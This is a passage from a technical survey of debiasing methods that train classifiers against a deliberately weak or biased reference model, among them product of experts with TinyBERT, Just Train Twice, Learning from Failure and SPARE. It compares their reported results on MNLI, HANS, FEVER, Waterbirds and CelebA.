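The first term is the product-of-experts loss, and the second is the main model's ordinary loss, weighted by α = 0.3. When the reference model confidently gives the right answer, the first term is close to zero, but the second still trains the main model to find that answer on its own. This resembles the annealing of Utama and colleagues, which also moves training closer to ordinary training, except that α stays fixed.

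However, adding the ordinary loss to the product of experts makes the main model keep more of the bias. Sanh and colleagues found that the main model's losses on individual examples correlated more strongly with TinyBERT's with the added loss than with the product of experts alone.

### Results on MNLI and HANS

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy, in percent, over six runs. The last column is for the hypothesis-only hard subset of Gururangan and colleagues.

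| Model | MNLI | HANS, bias-aligned | HANS, bias-conflicting | MNLI hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 66.9 ± 0.1 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 0.4 ± 0.3 | 46.7 ± 0.5 |
| BERT-base, ordinary | 84.5 ± 0.3 | 98.1 ± 0.6 | 26.7 ± 6.2 | 77.0 ± 0.4 |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 81.4 ± 0.4 | 81.1 ± 8.1 | 56.4 ± 5.9 | 76.5 ± 0.6 |
| BERT-base, ordinary loss added | 83.3 ± 0.2 | 94.5 ± 0.8 | 41.4 ± 8.3 | 77.6 ± 0.5 |

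On the bias-conflicting half of HANS, the product of experts raised accuracy from 26.7 to 56.4 percent, a gain of 29.7 points. Sanh and colleagues write that the improvement is 24 points, but that doesn't match the averages in their table. With six runs behind each average, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so the gain is clearly more than noise.

However, accuracy on the bias-aligned half fell by 17 points, so part of the gain on the bias-conflicting half comes from a general shift away from answering "entailment". Over both halves, HANS accuracy rose from 62.4 to 68.8 percent, close to the 68.5 percent Utama and colleagues got with a product of experts and their 2,000-example reference. Adding the ordinary loss preserves most of the accuracy on the bias-aligned half and on MNLI, but halves the gain on the bias-conflicting half.

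The gain also depends on the type of pair. When the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, accuracy on bias-conflicting pairs rose from 10.0 to 35.7 percent, but only to 18.0 percent when the ordinary loss was added. For pairs that reuse the premise's words in another order, accuracy with the added loss averaged 66.0 percent, but the standard deviation was 20 points.

Accuracy on the hard MNLI subset hardly changed: ordinary BERT reached 77.0 percent, and Sanh and colleagues reached 77.6 percent. They emphasize that their result beats the 76.8 percent of an earlier product of experts with a hypothesis-only reference. On a second hard subset, from genres that do not occur in the training data, both of their methods did slightly worse than ordinary BERT. TinyBERT learned the negation bias, but training against TinyBERT did not measurably help where the hypothesis alone is misleading.

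### Fact checking and reading comprehension

On FEVER, the fact-checking dataset, the results over six runs follow the same pattern as on MNLI.

| Model | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 69.4 ± 0.2 | 43.1 ± 0.2 |
| BERT-base, ordinary | 85.6 ± 0.3 | 55.1 ± 1.5 |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 82.0 ± 0.5 | 60.0 ± 3.3 |
| BERT-base, ordinary loss added | 85.3 ± 0.6 | 57.9 ± 1.4 |

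Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had done better with a hand-built reference. They gained almost 10 points on FEVER-Symmetric, twice as much as the product of experts with TinyBERT, and lost less on FEVER itself. *Guide the Learner* (2023), which also compares how strongly the reference and the main model rely on each word, uses both kinds of reference. For MNLI it uses TinyBERT with the settings of Sanh and colleagues, but for fact checking it uses a full-sized BERT that sees only the claims.

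For reading comprehension, Sanh and colleagues used SQuAD, in which a model answers a question by selecting words from a passage. The two challenge sets, AddSent and AddOneSent, add a distracting sentence to each passage. The scores are F1, which measures the word overlap between the selected answer and the correct one.

| Model | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 41.1 | 16.0 | 18.6 |
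| BERT-base, ordinary | 88.7 | 54.0 | 58.8 |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 83.1 | 54.9 | 58.4 |
| BERT-base, ordinary loss added | 86.5 | 56.8 | 61.0 |

The product of experts lost 5.6 points on SQuAD and gained almost nothing on the challenge sets. Adding the ordinary loss improved all three scores. Sanh and colleagues suggest that TinyBERT had learned more that was useful on this task, so the main model should not have been trained to avoid all of it. They don't report the spread over runs for SQuAD, so it is hard to know whether gains of two or three points are real. When they increased α from 0.1 to 1.9, the SQuAD score rose from 85.4 to 88.1, while the AddSent score fell only from 56.7 to 55.1.

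Sanh and colleagues also trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on other inference datasets that should not share SNLI's biases. Compared with ordinary training, the product of experts gained between 4 and 5 points on two datasets and less than half a point on two more. It lost 1.3 points on a fifth and 6.1 on a sixth, a diagnostic test with many kinds of inference. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because they chose the model for each dataset using that dataset's development set.

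Mendelson and Belinkov compared references more fairly by training BERT with different references and the same loss, which uses the squared weights of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues. Over five runs, ordinary BERT got 38.9 percent of the bias-conflicting overlap pairs in HANS right. BERT got 57.1 percent when trained with a small-sample reference (standard deviation 13 points) and 75.3 percent with TinyBERT as the reference (4.8 points). Training with the small-sample reference failed to converge in some of their settings, so TinyBERT seems more dependable, at least for this bias. As with the hand-built references, the main model still represented word overlap, which a simple classifier detected 93.6 percent of the time.

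### How small the reference has to be

Sanh and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with larger references, up to a BERT with 41.4 million parameters. The main model's accuracy on the bias-conflicting half of HANS rose as the reference grew, while its accuracy on MNLI fell, slightly at first and then steeply. With the largest reference, the main model got 97 percent of the bias-conflicting pairs right, but only 3 percent of the bias-aligned pairs and 28 percent of MNLI.

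HANS accuracy averaged over both halves was 50 percent, which a model can also get by always rejecting entailment, so the 97 percent is not a success. On MNLI, the main model did worse than the 33 percent expected from random guessing.

The larger references still had the overlap bias. In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) fine-tuned the same series of small BERT models on MNLI.

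| Model | Parameters | MNLI | HANS, both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny (TinyBERT) | 4.4 million | 67.4% | 50.0% |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 million | 76.3% | 52.3% |
| BERT-small | 29.1 million | 78.4% | 51.1% |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 million | 80.0% | 52.0% |

All four score near 50 percent, which a model would get by always answering "entailment", so they probably rely on overlap about equally. But BERT-medium gets 80 percent of MNLI right, close to BERT-base's 84 percent, so it has learned much of the intended task as well as the bias.

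That knowledge causes the collapse. Suppose the correct label is entailment, and the larger reference gives it a probability of 0.98 and each of the other two labels 0.01, while the main model gives entailment only 0.10 and each of the others 0.45. The main model alone would be wrong, but the combined prediction gives entailment a probability of 0.92. The loss is only 0.09, so training does little to correct the main model.

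Training pushes the main model hard away from the reference's answer on the few examples that the reference gets confidently wrong. The main model can lower its loss on those examples by giving less probability to whatever label the reference would choose, and doing so adds little to its loss on the examples that the reference gets right. This teaches the main model to discount a shortcut if that is all the reference has learned, but to avoid correct answers if the reference has learned most of the task.

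A larger reference also fits its training examples better, including the bias-conflicting ones. It therefore probably makes even fewer mistakes on those than you would expect from its accuracy on new examples, which leaves the main model with less to learn from.

A model with few parameters is not necessarily weak. Bhargava and colleagues also tested ALBERT, a variant of BERT that uses the same parameters in every layer. Its base version has only 11 million parameters, about as many as BERT-mini, but it scored 84.2 percent on MNLI and 69.2 percent on HANS. It would make a poor biased reference model because it has learned the task well and relies less on word overlap.

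Some independent evidence supports choosing the smallest model. *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers* (2022) compared reference models ranging from BERT-tiny to BERT-base for handling particular biases. BERT-tiny worked best for two of them, one in MNLI and one in FEVER. An overconfident reference model lowered in-distribution accuracy.

### Training the small and the large model together

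Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, had the same problem with small models that were still fairly strong. When they trained a small model alone, froze it and then trained a large model in an ensemble with it, the results were always poor and sometimes close to random guessing. They concluded that the small model had probably learned far more than the bias.

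Their alternative is to train both models at once, so that the small model can leave part of the task to the large one. Write h(k) for the large model's output for label k, l(k) for the small model's, and π(k) for how common the label is in the training data. After rescaling, these give three predictions:

ensemble(k) ∝ h(k) · l(k) · π(k)

small(k) ∝ l(k) · π(k)

large(k) ∝ h(k) · π(k)

Training minimizes

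loss = −log ensemble(c) − 0.2 · log small(c)

and at test time the large model predicts alone.

The first term depends only on the combined prediction, so it doesn't matter which model contributes a given pattern. The second term rewards the small model for being right by itself. If both models could learn a pattern, the loss is lower when the small one does. The large model has to learn the patterns that are too complex for the small one.

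The large model could still learn the simple patterns too, so Clark and colleagues added a step to discourage this duplication. Each model outputs one number per label, and a linear classifier turns these numbers into h(k) or l(k). For every training batch, they refit both classifiers so that each predicts the labels as well as possible from its own model's numbers alone.

Suppose two labels are equally common and a clue points to the right one 90 percent of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. If both models have picked up the clue, each gives odds of 9 to 1, and the ensemble multiplies them to 81 to 1, or almost 99 percent. This overconfidence raises the ensemble's average loss from 0.33 to 0.45. Training can reduce this loss by removing the clue from one of the models, and because of the second term, the total loss is lower if the small model keeps it. The two models then become independent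 given the label, as a product of experts requires.

Clark and colleagues tested the method on images, on questions about images, and on MNLI:

- In three versions of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they added colors that matched the digit in 90 percent of the training images. The challenge set has random colors.
- VQA-CP contains questions about images, and the usual answers differ between training and test data. For questions that begin "What color is", the most common answer is "white" in training and "black" in the test.
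- ImageNet Animals contains photographs of six kinds of animal, and the challenge set has misleading backgrounds, such as a fish on dry land.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs (100 runs for MNIST). The "hand-built" column gives the accuracy after training against a reference that captures the known bias. Clark and colleagues treat these results as a rough upper limit.

| Challenge set | Ordinary | Mixed capacity | Hand-built | In-distribution, ordinary | In-distribution, mixed capacity |
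|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, colored background | 67.8 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 95.5 | 93.9 |
| MNIST, colored patch | 58.5 | 74.3 | 73.0 | 90.3 | 86.7 |
| MNIST, colored stripes | 88.8 | 92.4 | 91.3 | 94.7 | 93.7 |
| VQA-CP | 57.7 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 77.0 | 74.0 |
| MNLI hard | 75.6 | 77.6 | 79.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| HANS | 61.0 | 64.4 | 67.9 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| ImageNet Animals | 78.4 | 80.0 | 87.7 | 90.7 | 90.1 |

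Accuracy rose on every challenge set and usually fell only slightly on in-distribution data. On MNLI it fell by 1.0 point, compared with more than 7 when the hand-built hypothesis-only reference was used. The method closed most of the gap to the hand-built reference on VQA-CP, about half of it on MNLI hard and HANS, and less than a fifth on ImageNet Animals. The gain on HANS was 3.4 points, about half of what Sanh and colleagues gained over both halves of the set with a frozen TinyBERT.

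Part of the VQA-CP result comes from an extra step at test time, in which the small model first rules out answers to which it assigns a probability near zero, such as a color in reply to a "How many" question. Using a simple pattern is legitimate here. Without this step, the large model scored 66.1 percent.

The independence step was essential on VQA-CP, where accuracy without it was 59.1 percent, barely higher than with ordinary training. On MNLI hard and HANS, it changed accuracy by less than half a point. On ImageNet Animals, it lowered accuracy by a point, apparently because the model fits almost all of its training images, which interferes with refitting the classifiers.

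Clark and colleagues used development data from the challenge sets to help choose the weight of 0.2, so they used some knowledge of the biases. They limited this by keeping the same weight for every dataset.

Training the models together also still required choosing the right capacity for the small one. When both models were the same size, results were often worse than with no debiasing, and the model in the small model's role matched or beat the other on in-distribution data. For MNLI, Clark and colleagues first tried using BERT's own third or sixth layer as the small model. Neither helped, possibly because even BERT's lower layers can represent a lot, so they switched to a simple network that had no pretraining and ignored most of the word order. For ImageNet Animals, a small model that branched off after the first block of the image network worked best. Branching after the second block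 gave slightly weaker gains, and branching after the third made results worse.

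## Shorter training: Just Train Twice and its successors

Utama and colleagues rejected a copy of BERT from early in training as a reference model because its probabilities were too even. That doesn't matter if the main model's training depends only on which examples the reference model gets wrong. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) therefore stopped training the reference model early and kept only a list of its mistakes.

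They tested the method on datasets with known groups, where a group combines a label with a value of the biased feature. Two of the datasets consist of images:

- Waterbirds shows birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95 percent of the waterbirds are in front of water and 95 percent of the landbirds are in front of land. In the test data, half of each kind are in front of each background.
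- CelebA, the set of face photographs that Hu and colleagues used for smiling, has blond hair as the label here. Most of the blond people in the training data are women.

An ordinary model does worst on waterbirds in front of land, which make up 1.2 percent of the Waterbirds training images, and on blond men, who make up 0.9 percent of CelebA's.

Just Train Twice has four steps:

1. Train a reference model on the whole training set for T epochs, with the ordinary loss.
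2. Collect its error set (the training examples that it misclassifies).
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.
4. Train the main model on the new set.

Both models have the same architecture, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. Liu and colleagues chose 60 epochs and 100 copies for Waterbirds, one epoch and 50 copies for CelebA, and two epochs and six copies for the text datasets. Sixty epochs is relatively short for Waterbirds, a small dataset on which the main model could train for up to 300. Early stopping was only part of what made the Waterbirds reference model weak, because its learning rate was also a hundredth of the one they chose for ordinary training and its penalty on large weights was 10,000 times as strong.

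### Results on four datasets

The text datasets were MNLI and CivilComments. Groups in MNLI were defined by the label and by whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". In CivilComments, the model decides whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of a religion, race, gender or sexual orientation are correlated with the label.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which needs a group label for every training example. Group DRO minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

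loss = max over groups g of (average loss on the training examples in g)

They treated its results as an upper limit for methods that don't know the groups. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, Just Train Twice | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, Just Train Twice | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 | 97.3 | 93.3 | 93.5 |
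| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 | 95.6 | 88.0 | 92.9 |
| MNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 | 82.4 | 78.6 | 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 92.6 | 91.1 | 88.9 |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75 percent of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. The figure ranged from 48 percent on MNLI to 95 percent on CivilComments. Average accuracy fell by about four points.

Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, ran the published code three times per dataset and reproduced the image results, with worst-group accuracy of 86.8 percent on Waterbirds and 78.7 percent on CelebA. Their text results differed more from the original paper's. Worst-group accuracy was 68.1 percent on MNLI, almost the same as with ordinary training, and 77.7 percent on CivilComments, far higher than the original paper reports.

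### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues checked the error sets against the training data's group labels, which the method itself never uses. The first column below shows the share of the worst group that was in the error set, and the second shows the share of the error set that came from the worst group.

| Dataset | Share of the worst group in the error set | Share of the error set from the worst group | Share of the training data from the worst group |
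|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% |
| CelebA | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| MNLI | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| CivilComments | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% |

The MNLI figures imply that the error set held about 30 percent of the training data, a share similar to that of Utama and colleagues' error sets. Repeating so many examples does little to help a group that makes up 2 percent of them, which may explain the small gain.

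On Waterbirds, four fifths of the error set came from other groups. Liu and colleagues report how much more common each group was in the error set than in the training data, and Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, gives the size of each group. Together these give the approximate numbers of images in the last two columns:

| Group | Training set | Error set | Training set after repeating the error set 100 times |
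|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,900 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70 | 7,100 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 4,900 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 140 | 14,900 |

More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, which are bias-aligned. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because only 23 percent of the training images show waterbirds. A model can then lower its loss by predicting "landbird" for images it cannot classify with confidence.

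These images are useful. In the original training set, 85 percent of the birds in front of water are waterbirds, compared with 2 percent of those in front of land. After the repetition, the shares are about 68 and 56 percent, so the background only weakly predicts the label. Repeating only the bias-conflicting images in the error set would make waterbirds about 13 percent of the birds in front of water and 58 percent of those in front of land, so the background would predict the opposite label.

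Two experiments by Liu and colleagues fit this explanation. When they removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7 to 80.7 percent. Using the true group labels to repeat exactly the bias-conflicting images also worked less well than repeating the reference model's mixed error set, with worst-group accuracy of 75.9 percent on Waterbirds and 57.2 percent on CelebA.

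Liu and colleagues also tested whether the particular images in the Waterbirds error set matter. They replaced each one with a random image from the same group, and worst-group accuracy hardly changed (86.0 percent). The method therefore seems to work by changing group proportions, not by finding especially instructive images.

A coarser swap, which kept only the numbers of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images, did reduce worst-group accuracy, mostly when it replaced the bias-aligned images. Most bias-aligned images in the training set are landbirds on land, so this swap removes most of the extra waterbirds, which again suggests that the proportions matter.

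On the other datasets, too, much of the effect comes from rare labels. In CelebA's error set, blond men were 10.4 times as common as in the training data, and blond women were 5.4 times as common. Women who aren't blond were almost absent, although they also conflict with the bias. In CivilComments, toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned. The reference model had mostly picked out toxic comments, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the two labels works about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

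### When to stop the reference model

On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues varied T between 20 and 100 epochs. Worst-group accuracy was high when the reference trained for 40 to 60 epochs and lower when it trained for fewer or more. A reference trained too briefly makes many mistakes that have little to do with the background, while one trained too long has memorized the bias-conflicting images, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

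One could try to avoid choosing T by using the main model's current mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested this by starting with the usual error set and recomputing it from the main model during training. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6 percent with updates every 50 epochs, but 77.1 percent with updates every 10 epochs and 72.1 percent with updates every 20.

CVaR DRO, an older method without a reference model, trains at each step on the fraction of examples with the highest current loss. It reached 75.9 percent on Waterbirds. The examples it selected kept changing, and at some points they included only 20 percent of the waterbirds on land. A fixed list from a weak model seems to help because a group stays on the list even when the main model briefly does better on it.

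### Tuning with group labels

Just Train Twice uses no group labels for the training data, but Liu and colleagues chose T, λ and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set that has group labels. The main objection to calling the bias unknown is that, to label the groups, someone must already know that the background or the person's gender matters.

The objection matters in practice because when Liu and colleagues tuned the method on average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 62.5 percent on Waterbirds and from 81.1 to 40.6 percent on CelebA. Both results are worse than those of ordinary training tuned with group labels (72.6 and 47.2 percent). Tuning on average accuracy typically favored longer training and a weaker penalty on large weights, which let a model memorize the rare examples.

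The number of labels can be small. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, 119 images, worst-group accuracy was 86.9 percent, though with half as many it fell to 76.0 percent. On CelebA, a twentieth of the set, 993 images, was enough. Labeling a hundred or even a thousand images is manageable for someone who knows what to look for, so the main requirement is knowing what the bias is. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it as an open problem.

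Li, Liu and Hu proposed a way to stop training without group labels. They stop the main model when the classes have the most similar validation accuracy. With two classes, the quantity to minimize is

class difference = |accuracy on class 1 − accuracy on class 2|

and with more classes it is the average over all pairs. It requires only the ordinary labels. When they used it for Just Train Twice, worst-group accuracy was 87.1 percent on Waterbirds, compared with 86.8 percent with group labels. It fell from 78.7 to 75.4 percent on CelebA and from 68.1 to 66.5 percent on MNLI, and did not change on CivilComments.

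That is much better than tuning on average accuracy, but a small class difference doesn't guarantee that a model is equally accurate on all groups. Suppose 95 percent of the validation examples in each of two classes are bias-aligned, and a model follows the bias every time. It is 95 percent accurate on both classes, so the class difference is zero, but it gets every bias-conflicting example wrong. The rule is more informative on Waterbirds, where one class is much rarer and the validation set has equal numbers of each bird on land and water. Li, Liu and Hu also varied the sizes of classes and groups in three artificial datasets. A smaller class difference went with higher worst-group accuracy in every setting they tried, except where the difference only fluctuated around one value.

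### Making the reference model more biased

If the reference is useful because it is biased, one can also change its training to make it more so. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, had done this a year before Just Train Twice. They trained the reference with generalized cross-entropy, a loss that favors examples the model already finds easy. With b(c) for the reference's probability for the correct label, as before, the loss is

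loss = (1 − b(c)^q) / q

where q is a number between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the gradient of the ordinary loss multiplied by b(c)^q. As q approaches zero, this factor approaches one and training becomes ordinary. The table shows how hard each loss pushes up the score of the correct label when q is 0.5, the value Liu and colleagues chose when they ran this method on the image datasets.

| Reference's probability for the correct label | Push, ordinary loss | Push, generalized cross-entropy |
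|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

In ordinary training, an example the model gets badly wrong has the strongest influence. With this loss, its influence is about a tenth of that, so once the reference has learned the shortcut, the bias-conflicting examples do little to correct it. The loss was originally meant for training on data where some labels are wrong and the model should ignore them.

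Nam and colleagues trained the main model at the same time and weighted each of its examples by

weight = reference's loss / (reference's loss + main model's loss)

with the ordinary loss for both models. If the reference's loss on an example is 3 and the main model's is 1, the weight is 0.75. If the losses are 0.05 and 0.45, it is 0.1. The main model therefore concentrates on examples that are hard for the reference in particular, not on those that are hard for both.

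The approach assumes that a bias is harmful only if it is easier to learn than the task. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) supports this with X-rays in which the source of the image was correlated with whether the patient was ill. A model trained to recognize illness learned the source first. With the same correlation, a model trained to recognize the source showed almost no sign of using illness as a shortcut.

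In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, Learning from Failure improved on ordinary training but did worse than Just Train Twice on all four datasets. Its worst-group accuracy was 78.0 percent on Waterbirds and 77.2 percent on CelebA. It was also more sensitive to tuning, and its worst-group accuracy fell to 44.1 and 24.4 percent when they tuned it on average accuracy. They suggest that updating both models in turn makes training unstable.

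The method also needs enough bias-conflicting examples. Arora and Mazumder (2023), in *Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting*, tested it on 5,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles. The kind of image corruption predicted the label for 95 percent of them. The method beat ordinary training by only 1.3 points, probably because the main model memorized the 250 images that received most of the weight. They gained another 9.1 points by blending the images with the highest weights with other images of the same class, which gives the main model more varied examples.

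Later work kept the loss even when it changed the rest of the method. For example, *Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models* (2024) uses it to train a biased classifier.

Li, Liu and Hu increased the bias in another way. Their method, Bias Amplification, gives every training example i its own set of adjustable numbers b_i, one for each label, and adds them to the network's output f(x_i) during training:

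output = f(x_i) + λ · b_i

Here λ is the strength of this addition, not a number of copies. The numbers start at zero and stay small for examples that the network learns quickly. For other examples, they grow until they are enough to produce the correct label without the network. The loss then falls, and the example has little further effect on the network's training. After T epochs, Li, Liu and Hu remove the numbers and collect the examples that the network alone gets wrong. On Waterbirds, the numbers were clearly larger for bias-conflicting images.

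This makes the choice of T much less important. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in percent.

| λ | T = 80 | T = 100 | T = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no added numbers) | 82.2 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| 20 | 84.7 | 81.8 | 77.2 |
| 50 | 88.6 | 88.2 | 86.9 |
| 70 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 88.5 |

At the best T for each setting, the added numbers raise the result by only one to three points, from 87.1 percent to between 88.6 and 90.2 percent. Their main benefit is therefore to reduce the harm from stopping at the wrong time.

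Li, Liu and Hu continue training the reference model on the data with the repeated error set instead of starting a new main model. For every T they tried on Waterbirds, this worked better than starting over. With the class-difference rule and no group labels, the full method reached 89.1 percent on Waterbirds, 80.1 on CelebA, 70.8 on MNLI and 79.3 on CivilComments. These results are 0 to 3.4 points lower than those with group labels.

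### Clustering outputs after one or two epochs

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, argue that the right time to stop is much earlier. They analyzed a network with two layers and found that, in the first training steps, the influence of each feature on the output grows in proportion to the number of steps t. Apart from a common factor and small error terms, the influences are

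biased feature: t · s² · (n₁ − n₂) / n

intended feature: t · r² · n_c / n

Here s and r are the strengths of the two features in the input, n is the number of training examples, and n_c is the number in the class. Of the examples with the biased feature, n₁ belong to this class and n₂ to the other.

Waterbirds has 1,113 waterbirds, 1,057 of them in front of water. It also has 184 landbirds in front of water, so the difference is 873. If the formulas applied to these images, the background would have more influence than the bird when its squared strength was at least 1.3 times the bird's. The difference n₁ − n₂ cannot exceed n_c, so a biased feature has more influence early on only if it is stronger in the input. This defines precisely what it means for a bias to be easier than the task, at least for this simple network.

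Bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples of the same class should then get different outputs almost immediately, even if the network doesn't yet misclassify the bias-conflicting ones. Yang and colleagues' method, SPARE, trains a network for one or two epochs, then uses a standard clustering algorithm to group the examples of each class by their outputs. During the main training, it samples examples from small clusters more often.

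| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 83.1% | 81.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 91.6% | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO | 89.9% | 88.9% | 75.2% |

Better detection of the groups accounts for only part of SPARE's improvement over Just Train Twice. When Yang and colleagues combined SPARE's groups with the repetition used in Just Train Twice, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.2 percent. So about three of the 8.5 points between the two methods come from the groups, and more than five come from the sampling method. SPARE also needs less computation, because Just Train Twice repeats the error set, which makes the main training several times as long.

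On UrbanCars, the length of the reference model's training affects which of the two biases, background or nearby object, remains. With a reference trained for one epoch, Just Train Twice lost 8.1 points when only the background was misleading and 13.3 when only the object was. With two epochs, it lost 23.3 and 5.3 points. When both were misleading, it lost at least 40 points with either reference. Yang and colleagues explain that the error set contains only some of the bias-conflicting images, so the method must weight them heavily, which strengthens any other bias they share.

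SPARE lost only 8.9 points when both were misleading. That would put its worst-group accuracy at 87.7 percent, but it is 76.9 percent in the main results. The size of its advantage is therefore uncertain, though both figures are far above 55.8 percent.

On these benchmarks, Yang and colleagues still used group labels in the validation set to choose between the first and second epoch. They did not use such labels on a set of photographs with nine classes and no known bias. Instead, they looked at the clusters at epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8 and noticed that one cluster of insect photographs showed green leaves and that the network mistook many frogs for insects. Training with SPARE's clusters raised accuracy on frogs that conflict with this bias from 80.8 to 92.3 percent.

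This is closer to finding an unknown bias than anything in the benchmark results, although a person still had to recognize the pattern. All the reported accuracies for these frogs are multiples of 1/26, so the test group may have had only 26 images. In that case, the gain is just three more images classified correctly.

### Hiding the answer from the reference model

A reference model can also train for any length of time if it lacks the information needed for the real task. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a model that turns images and text into vectors (lists of numbers) in the same space. The method computes the vectors for the class names, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and removes those directions from each image's vector. It then trains a linear classifier to predict the label from what is left, which includes the background.

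This resembles the hypothesis-only models of 2018, which also lacked the information they needed. But a designer no longer has to decide which part of the input carries the bias, only to name the classes. Zhu and colleagues explain the effect with linear regression. If y₀ is the contribution of the removed information, the weight of the biased feature changes from γ to

γ′ = γ + (r_s · r_y) / (r_s · r_s)

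where r_s and r_y are the parts of the biased feature and of y₀ that the remaining features cannot predict. The weight rises if these two parts are positively correlated. On Waterbirds, a water background usually accompanies a waterbird, so it takes over some of the weight of the missing information about the bird.

With the smaller of the two main CLIP models, the reference model misclassified 80.4 percent of the worst group on Waterbirds, and that group made up 44.3 percent of its mistakes. With the same CLIP model, Just Train Twice's error set included nearly as much of the worst group (78.6 percent), but that group made up only 24.1 percent of the set.

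The main model is another linear classifier. Zhu and colleagues train it to predict both the label and whether the reference model was wrong, with a correction for the sizes of the resulting groups. They then add up the weights for each label. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The MetaShift task is to tell cats from dogs, and in the training data the cats are mostly indoors and the dogs mostly outdoors.

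| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear classifier | 7.9 | 11.9 | 75.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 61.7 | 60.2 | 78.5 |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate without removing class information | 81.6 | 70.0 | 89.2 |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | 84.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| Same main training with the true groups | 86.8 | 91.5 | 91.3 |

Removing the class information makes a large difference on CelebA but adds less than three points on the other two datasets, where most of the gain comes from correcting for group size. Using the biased reference model's mistakes, the method comes within 2.5 points of its result with the true groups.

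Zhu and colleagues trained for a fixed 100 epochs but still selected the final model by worst-group validation accuracy on most datasets. The exception was BAR, a set of photographs of six activities in typical places, which has no validation set, so they used the model from the last epoch. That model's worst-group accuracy was 76.8 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for Just Train Twice and 74.4 percent for CLIP without further training.

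### Early stopping in work of 2026

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, still rely on a model's mistakes, but use them to add permanent branches to the model. They train a classifier, move the examples it gets wrong to a "hard" branch of their class and the others to an "easy" branch, and then train the classifier to predict the branches too. This can be repeated to form a tree. On test images, the predicted branch indicates which kind of example the model has recognized. The hard branches included 82 percent of the landbirds on water and 73 percent of the blond men. They choose the tree's depth using the lowest validation accuracy among the branches, which requires no group labels.

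Kumar's reference model is an ordinary ResNet-50 trained to completion on Waterbirds, without early stopping. By the end of training, its loss no longer separates bias-conflicting images from the others, so he blurs each training image and records whether the prediction changes. He argues that the network classifies bias-aligned images by a common rule that still works on blurred images, but has memorized each bias-conflicting image from details that blurring removes.

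The prediction changed for about 70 percent of the images in each bias-conflicting group, compared with 7.3 percent of landbirds on land and 3.5 percent of waterbirds on water. Just Train Twice found more of the waterbirds on land (87.5 percent), but the approximate counts above suggest it found fewer than 40 percent of the landbirds on water. Kumar's test selected 462 images, of which 169 were bias-conflicting.

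He then divided each class by whether the prediction had changed and trained a new model, sampling equally from the four resulting groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3 to 80.8 percent, while using the true groups gave 85.8 percent. His method used no group labels at any stage. The result comes from one run on one dataset, and he did not compare the method directly with others or test other amounts of blur.

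The result also has a simpler explanation than memorization. Blurring removes the details of the bird but keeps the broad colors of the background, so a model that had properly learned to recognize a duck in a forest might also change its answer. If the bias were a fine detail, such as a small watermark, blurring would remove it and might leave the intended features intact. One would then need a different test, and choosing it would again require some idea of what the bias is.

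## A small biased expert in a reward model

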